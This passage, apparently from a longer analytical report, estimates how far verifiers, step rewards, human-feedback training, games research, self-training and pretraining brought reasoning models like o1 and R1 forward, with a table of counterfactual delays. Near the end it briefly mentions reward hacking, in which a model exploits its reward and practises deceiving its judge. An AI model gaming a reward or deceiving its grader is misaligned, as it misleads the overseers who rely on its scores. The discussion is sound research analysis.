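| Verifiers and step rewards | o1's scorer for choosing answers, and the GSM8K problems | Anyone with a majority vote and another set of problems | 0 to 3 months |
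| All research on human feedback | Practice and software for reinforcement learning on language models | Groups training on program tests or translation scores | 6 to 18 months |
| Game-playing research | Proof that thinking time pays, and some of o1's team | Reinforcement learning researchers from other fields | 0 to 12 months |
| Published self-training | Worked examples of sampling, checking and retraining | Almost any laboratory with an answer key | 1 to 6 months |
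| Progress in pretraining after 2022 | A model that sometimes solves hard problems | Nobody, quickly | About as long as the progress itself was delayed |

Lambert reports that, according to several sources, this kind of training became viable only with base models from about 2024. If so, better reward design could not have produced reasoning models much earlier, and the other lines of research can explain only why they arrived so soon after the base models were ready. The date is uncertain, though, because researchers infer it from when their attempts started to work, and OpenAI, which had stronger private models than most, reportedly made its breakthrough in 2023.

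Xiaomi's experience with an earlier model also supports giving pretraining a large share of the credit. The company found that the proportion of mathematics and code in the pretraining text limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Its MiMo model, with only 7 billion parameters, outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and programming. But this doesn't mean that any single pretraining project deserves a large share, because many companies were training better base models in 2023 and 2024 for commercial reasons. If one had stopped, another would have reached the same level before long.

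The R1 recipe could not exist without the idea behind self-training, which is to learn from checked answers. If only the self-training papers were missing, a programmer with a language model and a set of tests would soon think of the idea, as researchers in several fields had done. A few months seems enough for that, plus some time to discover which questions to discard.

Human feedback is harder to replace because its main contribution may have been practical. By 2024 the large companies had teams and software for running reinforcement learning on language models, and they had built most of this to train chatbots. CodeRL shows that the technique could have come from programming research, but it was a small project with modest results. The estimated delay of 6 to 18 months assumes that companies would have needed another reason to build the same teams and software. If they would have built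 them anyway to make chatbots pleasant, the delay would be close to zero.

Games research has the widest range of possible effects relative to its visible contribution. Its influence ran mainly through people such as Brown. Without them, reasoning models could have arrived a year later if they were decisive in persuading OpenAI to pursue the idea, or at almost the same time if OpenAI would have tried it anyway once its models were good enough.

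These estimates also depend on one another. Some participants in the Chinese session noted that if a model makes a thousand attempts at a problem and none comes close, it learns nothing from having its answers checked, while a decent process reward could still guide it toward a solution. Process rewards might therefore have mattered a great deal if base models had been weaker, and they turned out to be dispensable partly because pretraining had gone so well.

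### Did safety research speed up capabilities?

Lightman and colleagues welcomed a safer method that also solved more problems. People who think society needs more time to prepare for powerful AI have reason to see the better performance as a drawback, because it helps companies build more capable models sooner.

Losing step rewards would probably have made little difference, since neither published recipe uses them. OpenAI may have used them in ways it hasn't disclosed, but it could have had the people who developed them work on reasoning even without any interest in safety.

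The arguments about human feedback are more evenly balanced. In one reply to the charge of acceleration, Lambert writes in Interconnects that standard training on human feedback, as in InstructGPT and Llama 3.1, mostly controls a model's style and slightly improves only a few abilities. About 80% of the preference data for Llama 3.1 was general chat. If Lambert is right, human feedback did little directly to teach models to reason.

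Human feedback research may have contributed more indirectly than directly. Because the algorithms are the same, a company that could already train on human feedback needed only to replace the reward model with an answer checker. Human feedback also made chatbots easier to sell, and the revenue and investment that followed helped pay for larger models. This funding could have mattered more than anything visible in a recipe, but it is the hardest effect to attribute to safety researchers, because every company selling a chatbot needed it to follow instructions.

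Publishing a warning about reward hacking also unavoidably helps both capability and safety. A developer who avoids a reward that a model can exploit wastes less computation and gets a model that is more capable and has had less practice at deceiving its judge. If the guesses in the table are roughly right, research on verifiers and step rewards brought reasoning models forward by weeks, or a few months at most. Research on human feedback may have brought them forward by a year, but only if commercial developers would have been slow to invent its methods themselves.
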